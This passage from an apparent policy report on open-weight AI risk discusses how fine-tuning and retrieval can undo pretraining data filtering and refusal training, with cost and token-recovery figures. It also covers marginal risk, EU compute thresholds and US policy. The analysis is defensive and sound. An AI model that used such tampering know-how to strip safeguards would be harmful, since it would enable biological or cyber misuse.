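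*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), however, estimates that a full-parameter run of ten thousand steps costs only about 50 dollars if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and suggest that the real obstacle is getting the text. Making the datasets and tests they used cost more than 200,000 dollars, and truly dangerous text should be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how good the text needs to be, so it is unclear how much protection this obstacle offers.

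Filtering also has weaknesses that more filtering won't fix. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, so an attacker could recover some of the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search tool. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the text directly, which limits how much the model adds. Filtering also doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, because neither depends on specialist facts.

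How the developer filters the training data also matters. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter that roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. A model can evidently learn a subject from half the material, so a developer has to show what knowledge the filtering removed, not just report that it filtered the data.

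Newer experiments have produced a wide range of results:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after pre-training. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents raised that to 13 times.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one as it did after filtering alone.
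- The study of protein models found that filtering out viral proteins weakened the larger models more and made the loss costlier to reverse. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning and probing can get around such safeguards.

The factor of 1.5 is far below the tenfold advantage in Deep Ignorance. The two studies used different models, rival defences and measures of recovery, so neither figure is a safe basis for predicting another model's behaviour. If DETER's factor of 20 applied to Deep Ignorance, which nobody has shown, a 50-dollar run would cost 1,000 dollars. That might deter a hobbyist, but it would be trivial for the attacker OpenAI imagined. The attacker would also need far more text or have to reuse the same text many times.

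Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than biology. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to defending against hackers. Removing everything useful to an attacker might also make the model a poor programming assistant.

### The dispute over marginal risk

A model without refusals may still add little danger if people can already get the same help cheaply and easily elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the extra harm it makes possible beyond what people could do with existing models, search engines and books. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends measuring this risk by comparing a new model with those alternatives, and notes that most current evaluations don't do this systematically.

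On this view, cheap fine-tuning often changes little. Some models rarely refuse harmful requests even before they are altered. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmful answers in TamperBench before any tampering, and the benchmark's most damaging attack raised that only to 0.90. A developer can also point to stronger models that are already available. NVIDIA's page for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, lists six biology and chemistry tests, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scores higher on all of them. If the tests are a fair guide, withholding Muse Glimmer would deny little to someone who could download Kimi K3 instead. However, the page doesn't give scores after hostile fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which model could be made more dangerous.

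Critics worry that the small increases allowed by such comparisons will add up. If every developer may release a model that scores up to 2 points higher than the best one already available, ten releases can raise the score by 20 points without any single developer adding much. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Capabilities may already be high even when the differences between models are small. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the best models on OpenAI's test of tacit biological knowledge in 2025, open and closed, were within five points of its estimate for human experts.

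Comparing an open-weight model with closed models tends to make its release look safer than it is, so other open-weight models are a better baseline. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology questions, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. But an attacker using the public o3 has to get past its refusals while OpenAI watches for misuse, and the company can close the account or fix the weakness. Someone running gpt-oss at home faces none of these obstacles, so the two models could pose different risks even if their scores were equal.

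An attacker also gains more from the same cheap fine-tuning as models become more capable. Removing the refusals of a model that knows little biology achieves little, but spending the same 200 dollars on a model that could guide a novice through a dangerous project would achieve much more. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives R1 as an example of how better reasoning makes misuse more practical when safeguards fail. So even if nobody has done much harm with earlier open models, that is only weak evidence about how much harm people could do with the next one.

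The marginal argument is convincing for a model that is clearly weaker than existing open models. It is much less convincing for the strongest open model, because releasing it raises the baseline against which later releases are compared. The developer of that model has the most reason to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's and to set in advance a capability level above which it will not publish the weights, regardless of what its closed competitors offer.

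A developer that is still unsure can postpone releasing the weights, which is irreversible. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing in stages, for instance by first offering the model to a small group or through a hosted service. If the service includes fine-tuning, the developer can see what people try to train the model to do. Casper and colleagues suggest placing few restrictions on the training data at this stage, so that any misuse is realistic. The developer can also release part of the model and keep the rest on its servers, but users can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model must stay private to prevent this.

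### When a fine-tuner counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies the model can also become a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

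Fine-tuning on a single GPU comes nowhere near that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Full-parameter training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and LoRA about four, or two thirds as many. The original training, the threshold and a LoRA run on 10 million tokens therefore compare as follows:

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
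| Threshold | one third of the original | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| LoRA run | 4 × 8 billion × 10 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The threshold is 750,000 times the compute used in the LoRA run. An A100 working at its full rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second would finish the run in 17 minutes but take 24 years to reach the threshold.

A fine-tuner may not know how much computation it took to train the original model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include an annex on estimating it from the hardware or the model's architecture. If it can't be estimated, fixed thresholds apply. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives them as a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Even the lower threshold is about 100,000 times the computation used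 in the LoRA run.

This threshold is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's risk. The heaviest attacks in Deep Ignorance used 305 million tokens on models trained with 550 billion, about 0.06 per cent of the original training, and would have to be about 600 times larger to reach one third. Technology's Legal Edge says that whether a change is significant is decided case by case, so a small but dangerous modification might count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this, because it says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances and names the computation threshold as the test.

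A high threshold is reasonable because a low one would impose paperwork on every student who publishes an adapter, and someone planning a crime would ignore it. For most models, a modifier who crosses the threshold only has to document the change, summarise the additional training data and have a copyright policy covering that data. The full duties, including notifying the Commission, apply only to modified models with systemic risk. But since nearly all fine-tuners fall outside these rules, regulators who want to use the rules to reduce the risk of tampering have to apply them to the original developer before the weights are public.

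### Open weights in current US policy

The United States has left open-weight models out of its main testing programme. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, White House officials told the leading American companies that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times), which cites people familiar with the meeting. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. At that point the government had not published the scheme and was considering keeping it private.

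The exemption looks backwards on technical grounds. A company can correct a closed model after a bad test result, but it can't correct copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption may matter little in practice, though, because the scheme is voluntary and Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, might not have taken part. The government can also test publicly available weights without anyone's permission. Such tests could warn people about a model and help them prepare, but they couldn't stop its release.

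The companies disagree about how to regulate open-weight models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, argues that open-weight models benefit AI's long-term development and help make it more secure. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open weights. It also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. All these companies have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI face price competition from open models, while Microsoft and Google sell access to them.

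In July, the White House reportedly preferred to ban particular Chinese models on security grounds rather than ban them all. The Decoder notes that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests, so the argument for a ban rested partly on what later models might do. A ban could keep American companies from offering a model but would be much harder to enforce against individuals who already had a copy. In August, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, which did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

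Export controls are another option. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, and in July a White House official accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of acquiring NVIDIA's Blackwell chips illegally. Restricting access to large numbers of these chips could slow the training of the next strong open model, but it would do little to stop someone from fine-tuning an existing one, which may take only a single consumer GPU.
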